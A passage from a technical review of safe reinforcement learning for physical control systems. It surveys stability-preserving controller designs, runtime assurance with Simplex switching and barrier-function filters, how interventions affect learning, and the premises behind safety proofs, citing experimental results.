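The outer loop can choose the controller's settings instead of its targets. Many industrial processes use PID controllers, which compute a command from the current error, its sum over time and its rate of change, each with an adjustable weight. In *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the learner picks these weights from a fixed range and runs the process with them for an episode. If the running score crosses a limit based on a benchmark, the controller returns to its original weights. This ends a bad trial early, but only after the plant has begun to perform badly.

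*Reinforcement Learning based Design of Linear Fixed Structure Controllers* (Lawrence, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) includes stability in the reward instead. This requires no process model, but a reward only discourages unstable settings, and the learner may have to try some before learning that they score badly.

Limiting the learner to a range that contains only stable settings is a firmer restriction. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026) describes a policy for robot arms that chooses controller parameters from a convex region with flat sides. In earlier work, the learner adjusted the torques directly, with a shield based on a Lyapunov function. The shield's activation rate reached about 70 per cent on arms with many joints.

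In the example plant, the learner can change *k* at every step within the range −1.4 to 0.4, because each of these values shrinks the error by at least 10 per cent. With two or more state variables, however, switching rapidly between settings can make the plant unstable even if each setting is stable on its own, as happened with the red and blue controllers.

### Building from modules that contract

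A system is contracting if any two of its trajectories converge under the same inputs. Two copies of the example plant that start 4 apart are 2 apart after one step and 1 apart after two, whatever disturbances they share. Contraction is useful for learners because it doesn't depend on a particular operating point, which may move when the task changes.

Contracting modules also remain contracting when connected in a chain. Suppose two modules each halve any difference at every step. If the first influences the second but not the reverse, the pair still contracts, because the second settles once the first has. A loop can make the pair unstable. If each module also adds twice the other's state to its own, differences can grow by a factor of 2.5 at every step.

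*Stable Modular Control via Contraction Theory for Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Slotine and Pham, 2024) changes the plant's coordinates so that it becomes such a chain, and gives each module its own network. The restriction then applies to the slope of each network's output. In the example plant, a correction that is any function of *x* preserves contraction if its slope stays between, say, −1.4 and 0.4. Because this condition takes the slope's sign into account, it recovers nearly the whole range that the small-gain rule cut in half.

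The method needs a local linear model of the plant and as many commands as controlled variables. It has to recalculate the change of coordinates at every step, which takes a lot of computation for large plants, and the proof assumes that the coordinates eventually stop changing. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their limits can be stricter than necessary.

In one simulation, a peg had to touch an elastic surface with a set force. An ordinary learned policy performed well, but 8 of its 8,000 test trajectories oscillated. When the stiffness and other properties went beyond the training range, the number rose to 163. The slope-limited policy stayed accurate under these changes, with errors about a hundred times smaller than the ordinary policy's. A designer who ran a few hundred tests within the training range could easily have missed the ordinary policy's fault, which appeared there only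 once in a thousand trajectories.

A harder simulated task required a robot to open a lid, insert the peg into a slot and push an obstacle aside to reach a hidden goal. Only the version with stability limits learned the task within 12 million steps. Without the limits, the robot moved unstably past the goal. The simulated objects could sink into one another slightly, which may have made the task easier than it would be on a real robot.

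### Feeding the learner only surprises

Another approach restricts the learner's input. The trusted core predicts each measurement from a model, and the learner receives only the difference between the measurement and the prediction.

In the example, the prediction is 0.5*x* plus the correction. If the model is exact, the surprise equals the disturbance, however large the correction was. The learner's correction is *q* times the latest surprise. This correction moves the plant, but the prediction already includes that movement, so it causes no further surprise. With no feedback loop in which a signal could grow, the system is stable for every *q*.

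The system may still perform terribly. With *q* = 100, a disturbance of 1 leads to a state of 100.5 at the next step, which then halves at each step. With *q* = −0.5, the correction cancels the disturbance's effect exactly. No value of *q* makes the system unstable, so training only has to find one that performs well.

Engineers call this the Youla parameterisation, after one of the people who developed it in the 1970s. Hespanha and Morse used it for switching. It describes all stabilising linear controllers because the learner can use old surprises as well as the latest one. For example, the correction −*x* is stable, but the small-gain rule excludes it. Here it can be written as minus the latest surprise, plus half the one before, minus a quarter of the one before that, and so on. The weights fade away exactly when the choice of *k* is stable.

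*Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System* (Wang, Barbara and colleagues, 2021) extends this result to neural networks. The plant is linear, and the predictions come from an observer, a program that estimates the state from incomplete measurements. The paper proves that a stable network fed with surprises always gives a stable system, and that every stabilising controller of a broad nonlinear class has this form. Here, stable means contracting and limited in its response to changes in the disturbances.

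The network still has to be stable, and training could easily make an ordinary one unstable. A memory cell that multiplies its content by some factor at each step is stable only if the factor is between −1 and 1. If the software computes that factor as the hyperbolic tangent of a trainable number, any value of the number gives a stable cell. Wang and colleagues use a recurrent equilibrium network (REN), a much more flexible network that is also stable for any values of its trainable weights. Standard training software can then adjust the weights without a projection step. The combined design is called a Youla-REN.

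This guarantee covers a network with fixed weights, so it suits training that updates the weights between runs. If the weights changed at every step, the same switching problem could arise in the network's memory, and a designer would also need to limit how the weights change.

The restriction also suits software that generates controllers. In *Generative design of stabilizing controllers with diffusion models*, Cercola, Materassi and Formentin (2025) trained a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to produce Youla parameters for a given linear plant and performance target. If the plant description is correct, a poor output can miss the target but cannot destabilise the plant.

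### How model error restores a limit

Suppose the plant's true coefficient is 0.6 but the model still uses 0.5. The surprise is now 0.1*x* plus the disturbance, so it depends on the state, and through the state on earlier corrections, which closes the loop again. The equations for the state and the surprise combine into λ² − 0.6λ − 0.1*q* = 0. The plant is stable only if both solutions for λ are smaller than 1 in size, which holds for *q* between −10 and 4.

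The small-gain rule also applies here. The plant's gain is now 2.5, and the model error is a tenth of the state, so the gain from correction to surprise is 0.25. The rule therefore allows *q* between −4 and 4.

| Correction | Range if the coefficient is 0.5 | Range if it is really 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| *k* times the state, small-gain rule | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.4 to 0.4 |
| *k* times the state, true range | −1.5 to 0.5 | −1.6 to 0.4 |
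| *q* times the surprise, small-gain rule | any value | −4 to 4 |
| *q* times the surprise, true range | any value | −10 to 4 |

Under the small-gain rule, the limit on the learner's gain is ten times as high for the surprise-based learner as for one that receives the state. The surprise-based learner's limit depends on the model's error, so a designer has to estimate that error in advance, as with other model-based guarantees.

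### What is lost in nonlinear plants

Barbara and colleagues studied how much of this holds when the plant is nonlinear. If the sensors measure the whole state exactly, the full result still holds, so a contracting network gives a contracting system and every suitable controller has this form. If they measure only part of the state, a weaker result holds: bounded disturbances cause a bounded response. Contraction can fail when a nonlinear plant is only partly measured and has unknown disturbances.

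Their counterexample is close to the plant above. The next state is 0.5|*x*| plus the correction and the disturbance. The observer runs the same equation without the disturbance and never resets to the measured state, so its error accumulates. Because of the absolute value, that error depends on the corrections, which creates a feedback loop even though the model is correct. The learner's correction is 2.5 minus five times the surprise, capped at zero.

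Under a constant disturbance of 2, the outcome depends on the starting point. If the state starts at 0 and the estimate at −1, the state settles at about −1.4. If the state starts at −1 and the estimate at 0, the state cycles forever through roughly 6.3, −0.9 and −9.3.

Neither trajectory grows without limit, and Theorem 4 in the paper proves this in general. Under its assumptions, trajectories that receive the same inputs end up within a tube whose width is proportional to the largest disturbance, and they converge completely if there are no disturbances. Barbara and colleagues call this property *d*-tube contraction. This property holds mainly because the observer is itself contracting, so its error stays within a bound that the learner cannot affect.

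The loss matters for testing because an engineer who tried only the first starting point would conclude that the plant settles down and miss the cycle. Limiting the learner's gain restores full contraction but removes some of the freedom that made the design attractive.

### Three experiments with the Youla-REN

Barbara and colleagues tested the design in three simulations. The first used a nonlinear plant with three state variables, two of them measured. The reward penalised only control effort, so doing nothing would have earned the highest reward but let the plant become unstable. The Youla-REN reduced this penalty well below the base controller's and still kept the plant stable.

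The second task was a classic linear problem in which the best controller is very close to unstable ones. The baseline was a residual policy that used the same kind of network as the Youla-REN but received the measurements themselves. The Youla-REN approached the best possible cost smoothly, but the residual policy never did, and some of the controllers it tried during training were unstable.

Other residual policies looked stable throughout the 100-second training runs and performed better than the base controller, but diverged in longer tests. A slow instability is easy to miss in a short test. In the example plant, a correction of 0.51*x* makes the error grow by 1 per cent a step. The error is less than three times its original size after 100 steps, but about 21,000 times after 1,000 steps.

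The third experiment added model error. A cart had to balance a pole whose mass could be from 0.14 to 0.35 kilograms, while the base controller assumed 0.2. Barbara and colleagues limited the Youla-REN's gain with the small-gain rule, after weighting the signals by frequency to make the limit less severe. The Youla-REN stayed stable over the whole range of masses, and its performance was close to that of a standard fixed controller designed using the true mass. A residual policy with a common type of recurrent network and no gain limit did well for most masses, but with a light pole it diverged soon after the training horizon ended.

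Barbara and colleagues also applied the small-gain rule to a residual policy, which performed much worse than the Youla-REN. Its permitted gain was 0.15, compared with 1.7 for the Youla-REN, but the two limits cannot be compared directly because the frequency weightings also differed by a factor of 20. They attribute the worse performance mainly to corrections affecting the measurements much more than the surprises, so the small-gain rule restricts a residual learner more. These results are good evidence for feeding a learner surprises when a decent model exists. However, two of the three plants were linear, where the theory is strongest, and none of the tests used real hardware.

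### Combining surprises with the state

A learner that receives only surprises has difficulty with tasks that depend on where the plant is. To steer around an obstacle, it would have to reconstruct its position from all the past disturbances. Furieri, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *MAD*, address this by splitting each correction into a magnitude and a direction:

correction = |magnitude| × direction.

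A stable network computes the magnitude from the starting state and the disturbances, which are reconstructed from the surprises. An ordinary network computes the direction from the current state, and the size of its output can never exceed 1.

Suppose the magnitude in the example plant starts at 4 and shrinks by 10 per cent a step. The direction network can output anything from full strength one way to full strength the other. The corrections fade and add up to at most 40, so the undisturbed state returns to zero whatever the network does. With a correct model, new disturbances can raise the magnitude again. Furieri and colleagues prove that if the magnitude can be any stable function of the disturbances, these policies are exactly the stabilising ones.

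Model error limits the magnitude network's gain to less than

1 / (γ(Δ)(γ(*F*) + 1)),

where γ(Δ) is the gain of the model error and γ(*F*) is that of the plant. With a true coefficient of 0.6 and a model that uses 0.5, these are 0.1 and 2.5, and the limit is about 2.9. It is stricter than the 4 calculated earlier because the formula also allows for errors in the modelled effect of the command.

Without any model, the magnitude can depend only on the starting state. The plant must then already be stable, and the learner's influence fades permanently, as it does with the decreasing trust coefficient of Li and colleagues. If a gust arrives late in the run, the base controller must compensate for it with almost no contribution from the learner.

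The experiment simulated two vehicles that had to swap sides through a narrow corridor. The base controller brought both to their targets but let them collide. After training, Furieri and colleagues exchanged the vehicles' starting areas, so that their best paths no longer crossed. The policies with a direction network handled this new task much better than one that received only disturbances, and about as well as an unrestricted network. This was true even of the version without a model, which trained more slowly. The stability guarantee therefore reduced performance only slightly in this experiment. The guarantee did not cover collisions, which the vehicles learned to avoid only because the reward penalised them.

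### Stability near the operating point

The surprise-based designs above start from a plant that is stable everywhere, either by itself or with a base controller. For many robots, engineers have only a controller designed from a linear approximation that works near the operating point. *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers as a linear feedback* (Furieri, 2026) shows that such a controller is enough for a local version of the result.

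The theorem covers continuous-time plants whose equations have the same form as those for the barrier-function filters and whose full state is measured. If a linear controller stabilises the plant's linear approximation, adding the output of suitable stable learned dynamics keeps the plant locally exponentially stable, meaning that deviations from the operating point shrink exponentially if the plant starts close enough to it. Conversely, every smooth controller that achieves this stability is a sum of these two parts. The learned part may react to the gap between the plant's state and an internal estimate, but it must settle by itself when that gap is zero. The controller contains the plant's equations, and Furieri leaves the effect of errors in them to future work.

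A locally stable plant may return to equilibrium only from states very close to it. Suppose the learner adds a correction of *cx*³ to the example plant. Near zero the cube is negligible, so the plant is locally stable for any *c*. But if *c* is 0.5, the plant returns to zero only from states smaller than 1 in magnitude, and if *c* is 50, only from states smaller than 0.1. Training could therefore shrink the region of attraction without violating the theorem. Furieri suggests combining the method with Lyapunov or barrier functions to estimate and enlarge the region.

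In a simulated test, a cart had to carry an upright pendulum to a target while the pendulum's tip avoided two obstacles. Furieri compared the new design, which included a direction network like MAD's, with two residual policies of about the same size, using five random initialisations each. The new design reached a lower training cost in fewer episodes. The residual policy with a recurrent network eventually came close. The one with a simple feedforward network became unstable and failed in one run, and its cost rose sharply in two others. All the training runs started within a small area about two metres from the target, so they show that the restriction helped training but not how far the region of attraction extends.

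## What the boundary does to exploration and learning

A learner improves by comparing its commands with their results, and a monitor or safety filter interferes with that comparison when it replaces a command before it reaches the plant. The result then comes from the replacement, not from the command the learner proposed. What the learner learns depends on which of the two commands the training software records and on whether the intervention carries a penalty.

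### Recording an intervention

Reinforcement-learning software usually stores each step as a state, a command, a reward and the next state. When the car is at position −8 with a speed of 3, the barrier-function filter with α(*h*) = *h* allows an acceleration of at most 0.17, so if the learner proposes 1, the filter reduces it to 0.17.

The software can record the learner's own command, 1, with the reward and next state produced by the filter's replacement, 0.17. This record is accurate for the car and filter together, since proposing 1 in this state does have that result, but not for the car alone. The learner is therefore learning to drive a car with a filter, and its training may not carry over if engineers remove the filter.

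Alternatively, the software can record the executed command, 0.17. That record correctly describes how the car responds, with or without the filter. But the data then contain no command above 0.17 in this state and don't show whether the learner proposed one. The critic, which estimates future reward, has to estimate the value of higher commands without data on them. If its estimates are too high, the policy will keep proposing those commands.

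Recording the executed command is also a problem for on-policy algorithms, whose calculations assume that the current policy chose every recorded command. The filter's replacements violate that assumption. Off-policy algorithms can also learn from commands that the current policy did not choose.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, found that training on replacement commands can fail completely, even with an off-policy algorithm. They trained controllers for a simulated inverted pendulum for a million steps, using one on-policy and one off-policy algorithm. In one version, the backup controller's command replaced each rejected command in the training data. In all 1,000 tests, the resulting controllers proposed a command from which the backup could not have recovered, after about 15 steps on average. In another version, the software recorded the rejected command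 with a large penalty, without executing it, and ended the run safely. Those controllers completed all 1,000 of their 500-step tests. The two versions differed in both the penalty and ending the run, so the experiment does not show which mattered more.

### Pushing against the filter for free

Recording the learner's own command has a different weakness. In the example, proposals of 0.2, 0.5 and 1 all become 0.17, so they lead to the same next state and reward. If the reward is higher the sooner the car reaches the wall without hitting it, training raises the proposed acceleration to 0.17, and random variation then carries it higher. Training doesn't bring it back down, because every proposal above 0.17 has the same result.

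The policy can end up proposing full acceleration everywhere. With the filter in place, this is optimal, since no other policy gets the car to the wall sooner. But the filter does all the braking, and without it the car would hit the wall at full speed.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this effect action aliasing. It occurs in any filter that picks the nearest safe command, because many unsafe commands share the same nearest safe one. They compare two ways of training with such a filter:

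- **The filter as part of the environment.** The critic rates the learner's proposals. Its ratings are flat beyond the edge of the safe commands, so they do not indicate which way to go back.
- **The filter as the last layer of the policy.** The critic rates only executed commands, and the software calculates how a change in the proposal would change the executed command. For an unsafe proposal, a small change towards or away from the safe commands has no effect, so this part of the calculation gives zero.

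Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable performance is the same in both designs, but training may not reach it. If the policy always chooses the same command in a given state, aliasing does more harm in the second design. The zero gradient there is exact, whereas the learned critic in the first design is never perfectly flat, and its small errors may happen to lead the policy back. The two designs produce identical updates for some algorithms that choose commands at random and use a critic that rates only states.

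The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed commands. With a weight of 1, the penalty in the example would be 0.69 for proposing an acceleration of 1, 0.11 for proposing 0.5, and zero for proposing 0.17. This pushes the learner back toward the safe commands, but it also changes the task and may keep the learner away from the boundary when the best course runs along it.

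### Training with runtime assurance and then removing it

The largest of these experiments on dependence is an early one, *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022). Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues first tried to reproduce earlier work on safe reinforcement learning, but almost all the reported improvements disappeared once they removed unfair advantages, such as easier starting conditions. They then trained 880 agents of their own, covering 88 configurations with ten random seeds each.

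One task was to keep a pendulum within 1 radian of upright. The other two were to dock a spacecraft, one in two dimensions and one in three. The spacecraft started at rest 100 to 150 metres from its target and had to come within 20 metres of it at no more than 0.2 metres per second. On the way, it had to obey a speed limit that fell from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres.

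Hamilton and colleagues used an on-policy algorithm, PPO, and an off-policy one, SAC, which also rewards varied commands. For docking, they tested Simplex switching and barrier-function filters, each in an explicit version that uses a precomputed safe set and an implicit version that simulates a backup manoeuvre. For the pendulum, they tested only implicit Simplex switching.

Some agents trained without runtime assurance, with or without a penalty for breaking the limits. The others trained with it in one of three ways: with no penalty, with a penalty for each intervention, or with the executed command in the record. Hamilton and colleagues tested each final policy 100 times, with runtime assurance on and off. The table shows how often PPO agents docked in two dimensions.

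| Runtime assurance in training | Penalty for interventions | Docked with it on | Docked with it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Simplex | no | 85% | 83% |
| Explicit Simplex | yes | 88% | 89% |
| Implicit Simplex | no | 92% | 34% |
| Implicit Simplex | yes | 73% | 46% |
| Explicit barrier filter | no | 96% | 23% |
| Explicit barrier filter | yes | 93% | 80% |
| Implicit barrier filter | no | 96% | 19% |
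| Implicit barrier filter | yes | 95% | 77% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with runtime assurance always risks making agents dependent on it, although only some become so. The random seed partly determines which ones. They judge explicit Simplex the most suitable for learning because it intervenes only at the last moment, which lets the learner gather more varied experience. Barrier filters helped agents first succeed sooner but also restricted what they tried.

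Explicit Simplex was less effective than its success rates suggest. Agents trained with it but without a penalty docked 83 per cent of the time when run without it, but they broke the speed limit on an average of 155 of their 230 steps. With the penalty, the average was about one violation per run. The unpenalised agents apparently sped even with Simplex on, because no other deduction in the scoring rules could explain their low average score of −22.5. So the penalty, more than the type of runtime assurance, seems to have taught the agents to obey the limit.

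Chance also had a large effect on the results. Agents trained without runtime assurance but with a penalty for violations appear once in each of the four two-dimensional experiments. Their training was apparently identical, yet their success rates without assurance ranged from 68 to 93 per cent. That makes small differences in the table unreliable, but not a fall as large as the one from 96 to 23 per cent. In three dimensions, the implicit barrier filter intervened on every step and cut the success rate of agents trained without it from 80 to 3 per cent. Because the filter was so strict, this result is weak evidence about implicit methods in general.

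The penalty was also small, at 0.001 per step. Penalised agents still triggered the explicit barrier filter on 199 of 512 steps and lost about 0.2 in reward, compared with the 1 they earned for docking. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of larger penalties for later work.

Recording the executed command worked badly with PPO. Agents trained this way never docked without runtime assurance. On the pendulum, they lasted all 200 steps with it but only 65 on average without it. SAC agents trained the same way did not have this problem on the pendulum. PPO is an on-policy algorithm, so it assumes that its own policy chose each command, which could explain the difference. This cannot be the whole explanation, because an off-policy algorithm also failed in the experiment by Phan and colleagues.

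The finding that on-policy algorithms gain more from runtime assurance is weaker, because the docking comparison is between PPO, which could learn the task, and SAC, which rarely docked in any configuration. Hamilton and colleagues also acknowledge that the environment's designers chose the rewards with PPO in mind.

The most reliable training method overall was a penalty for violations without any runtime assurance. This is useful in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. For training that has to be safe throughout, Hamilton and colleagues recommend runtime assurance with a penalty for interventions.

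### Later evidence on penalties

The 2025 experiments broadly support that recommendation. Markgraf and colleagues trained learners behind nearest-command filters on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, managing a building's energy use, and steering around obstacles to a goal. They used TD3, whose policy always chooses the same command in a given state, and A2C, whose policy chooses at random. Each result came from seven training runs.

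Without a penalty, TD3 did clearly better on three tasks when the filter was part of the environment, and several runs with the filter inside the policy never converged. Adding a penalty largely fixed this, and the best penalised version with the filter inside the policy always matched or beat the penalised version with the filter in the environment. That version also needed 3 to 12 times as much computing time, so treating the filter as part of the environment remains a sensible default.

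One of the penalties came from a second critic, which accounts for future interventions as well as the current one. It worked better than a simple penalty on the current correction in the pendulum, quadrotor and energy tasks, where good performance and safety mostly coincide. The simple penalty worked better in the obstacle task, where the shortest path runs close to the obstacles. All the penalties made A2C slightly worse on that task, and a large one could badly harm performance on the pendulum, so designers have to tune the penalty's size for each task. Markgraf and colleagues also cite experiments on real quadrotors in which penalties proportional to the correction worked better than constant ones or none.

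### Learning from rejected commands

In the original Simplex architecture, a controller that proposed an unrecoverable command stayed off until someone re-enabled it by hand. This is reasonable for a faulty program, which would only fail again, but further training can correct a learner. Phan and colleagues therefore designed Neural Simplex to retrain the learner while the backup controller runs the system.

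When the monitor rejects a command, the software adds it to the training data with a large penalty. The learner then runs in shadow mode, where it keeps proposing commands that the plant never receives. At each step, a simulation predicts what the proposed command would have done, and the software retrains the learner on the prediction. Adding random noise to these proposals lets the learner explore without moving the plant. Retraining worked best when the software also kept the original training data and collected new samples while the learner was in control.

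Phan and colleagues give two rules for returning control to the learner. Under the first, the software simulates the retrained learner for a set number of steps and returns control if the monitor would not have to intervene. Under the second, it returns control once the plant is a set distance inside the switching boundary. Their simulated rover used the second rule. Given the rover's top speed of 0.8 metres per second and its braking strength, the learner regained control when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 metres away, which ruled out another intervention for at least four steps. As with latching and hysteresis, the choice of rule affects how often control switches but not safety.

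The rover had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The backup controller took over in 456 of 10,000 runs and was in charge for about 71,000 steps, with one network update per step. Phan and colleagues then tested the network on its own from 1,000 starting points.

| Result in 1,000 tests | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 updates | After 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
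| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |
| Proposed an unrecoverable command | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |

These 71,000 updates improved the network more than three million further steps of ordinary training did, probably because retraining concentrated on situations where the network had just failed. In a second experiment, on a simulated artificial pancreas, Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network. It proposed unrecoverable doses in all 1,000 tests before retraining and in none afterwards.

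Both plants were simulated, so the one-step predictions were accurate. On a real machine, simulation errors would go directly into the training data, and the learner would get no correction from the plant for commands it had tried only in simulation.

### Updating the verified controller during training

Neural Simplex changes the learner but keeps the monitor and backup controller fixed. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) describes REVEL, a method that changes all three. The paper argues that a fixed shield can restrict exploration unnecessarily, and that the learner gains nothing useful while the shield acts, because its network does not affect the executed command.

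REVEL needs a verified controller to start with, and then repeats these steps:

1. **Lift.** A neural network learns to imitate the verified controller.
2. **Update.** The network improves by reinforcement learning. Its command goes to the plant only if every next state that a worst-case model allows lies in the verified controller's proven safe set. Otherwise, the verified controller acts.
3. **Project.** Software searches for a new controller that imitates the improved combination as closely as possible and can still be proved safe. This controller and its safe set replace the old ones.

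The verified controller is symbolic, meaning it consists of explicit formulas. It divides the possible states into regions and applies a linear rule in each. In the projection step, the software splits a region in two, fits a new rule to each half, and keeps the split if it brings the controller closer to the network's behaviour. The software never has to verify the network itself, which would be impractical. Anderson and colleagues report that leading tools could not verify any of their networks within half an hour.

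The new safe set can include states that the old one excluded. For example, if the learner finds a way to steer round a wall, a new backup that imitates it may be able to do the same. The monitor can then let the car get closer to the wall than it would with a backup that only brakes.

REVEL did better than a version with a fixed shield on four of ten simulated tasks, and much better on two of those. When following another car, the fixed-shield version slowed early, while REVEL closed the gap faster and braked later without a collision. Two ordinary learning algorithms, one designed to respect safety limits, each broke the rules during training on eight of the ten tasks.

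The main drawback is computation time. Updating the shield took an average of 87 per cent of the training time on eight of the tasks. In the slowest case, it took nearly eight hours, compared with 72 minutes for training the network. The method also needs a worst-case model that covers everything the plant might do. Anderson and colleagues built these models by hand and kept them fixed throughout training.

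### Shifting authority gradually

A designer can also blend the learner's command with a trusted controller's, and let the learner's share grow with experience. Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, present such a method, RL-AR, for cases like adjusting a patient's medication, where even the first attempt must not cause harm. The command in state *s* is

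β(*s*) × the base controller's command + (1 − β(*s*)) × the learner's command.

The base controller uses an approximate model of the plant to plan several steps ahead within the safety limits. A small network sets β for each state. At first β is close to 1 everywhere, so the base controller has nearly full authority. Training then adjusts β to maximize the critic's estimate of reward. Frequently visited states influence this training the most, so β should stay high in unfamiliar ones.

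The table shows the average number of failures in the first 100 training episodes, over five runs.

| Method | Glucose control with insulin | Glucose control with two hormones | Chemical reactor | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-AR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base controller alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learner alone | 19.0 | 59.4 | 99.2 | 93.6 |
| Base controller plus learned correction | 7.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

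After training, RL-AR performed better than the base controller on all four tasks, and about as well as an unrestricted learner or better. In the insulin task, it tolerated large errors in the patient model. It failed only when two of the patient's true parameters were both at or below three-eighths of their assumed values. The base controller caused these failures, and RL-AR recovered once its learner had adapted enough to correct the base controller.

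These are good results, but RL-AR has no monitor to stop a bad blend. Tian and colleagues prove a bound on how far the blend's expected reward can differ from the base controller's, but it doesn't limit visits to forbidden states. The bound also grows with the number of states, so it becomes infinite for a plant whose state varies continuously. The network that chooses β can generalise wrongly and lower β in states the plant has never visited.

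Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, tie the blend to a measured safety margin instead. One of them is Lui Sha, who helped to create Simplex. In their design, AutoSafe, the safe controller's share is

λ = (exp(*p*(1 − *m*)) − 1) / (exp(*p*) − 1),

where the margin *m* is 1 well inside the safe set and 0 at its edge. Halfway to the edge, λ is 38 per cent if *p* is 1 and 8 per cent if *p* is 5. The software learns *p* along with the policy, within fixed limits. If the monitor detects an imminent violation, λ becomes 1 and the safe controller takes over completely, as in Simplex.

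Blending keeps some of the training signal that a switch or a filter removes. If the learner changes its proposal by 1, the executed command changes by 1 − λ, which is above zero until the safe controller takes over completely. The random variation the learner uses to explore shrinks by the same factor, so the learner explores less as the plant approaches the edge.

Cao and colleagues tested the effect on learning with a simulated cart and pole whose safe controller always returned the cart to the centre. Simplex switching worked well when the learner's target was also the centre, but when the target was 10 or 20 centimetres away, the frequency of interventions stopped falling after about 20,000 steps and the critic's errors rose sharply. With smooth blending, the safe controller's share kept falling. This qualifies the earlier finding in favour of Simplex. In the docking tasks, runtime assurance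 enforced a speed limit, which suited a task that had to end slowly, whereas here the safe controller moved the cart away from any target that was off-centre.

The next table gives the average return followed by the number of safety violations, over five runs. Higher returns are better.

| Method | Cart and pole | Glucose | Quadrotor | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSafe | 478 / 0 | −131 / 0 | 741 / 0 | 2,015 / 0 |
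| Simplex switching | 385 / 0 | −124 / 0 | 18 / 50 | 1,881 / 0.2 |
| Barrier-function filter | 448 / 44 | −143 / 13 | 132 / 877 | 13 / 17,502 |
| Blend trained only for reward | 474 / 40 | −384 / 0 | 89 / 47,150 | 477 / 961 |

AutoSafe's advantage is clearest on the quadrotor. On the four-legged robot, its lead over Simplex is small compared with the variation between runs. A filter with a correct model and safe set should have no violations, so some of the results in the table reflect how well the particular filters suited these tasks.

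The last row is a method that Cao and colleagues attribute partly to the RL-AR paper. It did much worse here than RL-AR did in that paper's tests. The two groups may have used different base controllers. On the cart and pole, the reported average and spread imply that practically all the violations came from one of the five runs. An occasional bad run is a serious fault in a method meant for systems where even one failure is unacceptable, and it could easily fail to show up in a test of only five runs.

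AutoSafe also trained on a real cart and pole. A small onboard computer issued 50 commands a second, while a separate workstation updated the policy. Over three runs, performance improved safely and the safe controller's share declined.

### Widening the boundary

A tight boundary can prevent a system from collecting the data that would justify widening it. In the earlier example, the car with the barrier-function filter never braked harder than 0.45, so its records contain no measurement of full braking. Engineers had assumed a maximum of 1. If the brakes can deliver 1.2, the car could safely travel at about 4.4 at position −8 instead of 4, but more driving of the same kind would never reveal this. Shadow-mode training would not help either, because its predictions come from the same model that set the boundary.

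Some boundaries are tight only because the proof is weak. The model may already imply that a state is safe, even though the original calculation could not show it. Widening the boundary then requires more computation but no new data. REVEL finds a better controller and proves a new safe set for it. The adaptive Simplex design of Maderbacher and colleagues tries to prove additional states safe as the plant approaches them.

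If the model itself is too pessimistic, engineers need measurements to widen the boundary. They can often take them inside the existing safe set by choosing the right test. Full braking is safe when the wall is far away, so they could test the brakes there repeatedly and adopt a cautious estimate of braking strength, such as 1.1. The safe set then becomes the states in which −2.2*x*₁ − *x*₂² is zero or more, and the highest safe speed at position −8 rises to about 4.2. The car can now brake from higher speeds, which provides data for another cautious step.

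Statistical models can automate this cycle. A Gaussian process, for example, gives each prediction a margin of error that narrows as data accumulate nearby. Software can compute the safe set from the pessimistic end of that margin, then next test the states in the set where the margin is widest. Phan and colleagues also describe work by Fulton and Platzer in which the system learns changes to its model while preserving the verification.

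The wider boundary is only as reliable as the new estimate. If the brakes actually deliver only 1, they could not stop the car in time once it exceeds the old speed limit. Tests at lower speeds may also miss a fault that appears only at higher ones, such as overheating brakes. Engineers can reduce this risk by making the first runs at the new speeds towards an imaginary wall well in front of the real one.

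## What must be proved, and what can break the proof

Engineers can prove that a braking rule prevents a car from hitting a wall even if they don't analyse the learner that drives the car. The proof depends on five premises.

1. The specification captures what matters.
2. The plant model covers everything the real plant can do.
3. The monitor receives true measurements.
4. The trusted core is correct and acts in time.
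5. The learner can affect the plant only through the boundary.

If all five premises hold and the plant starts in its safe set, the guarantee holds for any learner, so retraining needs no new proof. The logic is sound, but each premise is a claim about a particular machine and may be false. A new learner can also make a true premise false, for example by using more of the computer's memory bandwidth.

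### Rules that conflict

Suppose an aircraft has two monitors, each with its own proof. One keeps it from hitting the ground by levelling the wings and pulling up. The other keeps it inside a permitted area by turning. The aircraft is diving, 450 metres from the edge of the area. Pulling up would carry it 500 metres forward, while turning would take only 400 metres but use up height it needs. Each monitor accepts this state because its own manoeuvre would still work. But pulling up would take the aircraft 50 metres outside the area, and turning would make it hit the ground.

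The state belongs to both safe sets, yet no available manoeuvre obeys both rules. Proving each rule separately therefore doesn't prove that the whole aircraft is safe. The best remedy is to compute one safe set for both rules together. If the aircraft can only pull up and then turn, it needs 900 metres, so the monitor has to step in while that much room is left. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that an integrated system could move the edge of the permitted area inwards when the ground is close. In a small area this may leave the learner very little room.

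A specification can also overlook harm caused by the safety mechanism itself. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters levels the wings and pulls up when a crash is imminent. Its requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. For instance, it must not act during aerial refuelling. A rule that only forbade hitting the ground would have allowed the system to pull up sharply while the jet was attached to a tanker.

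No one can prove that a list of rules is complete. But people can review a short list and add to it after an incident, which is much easier than reviewing everything a network might do.

### Wrong models and wrong measurements

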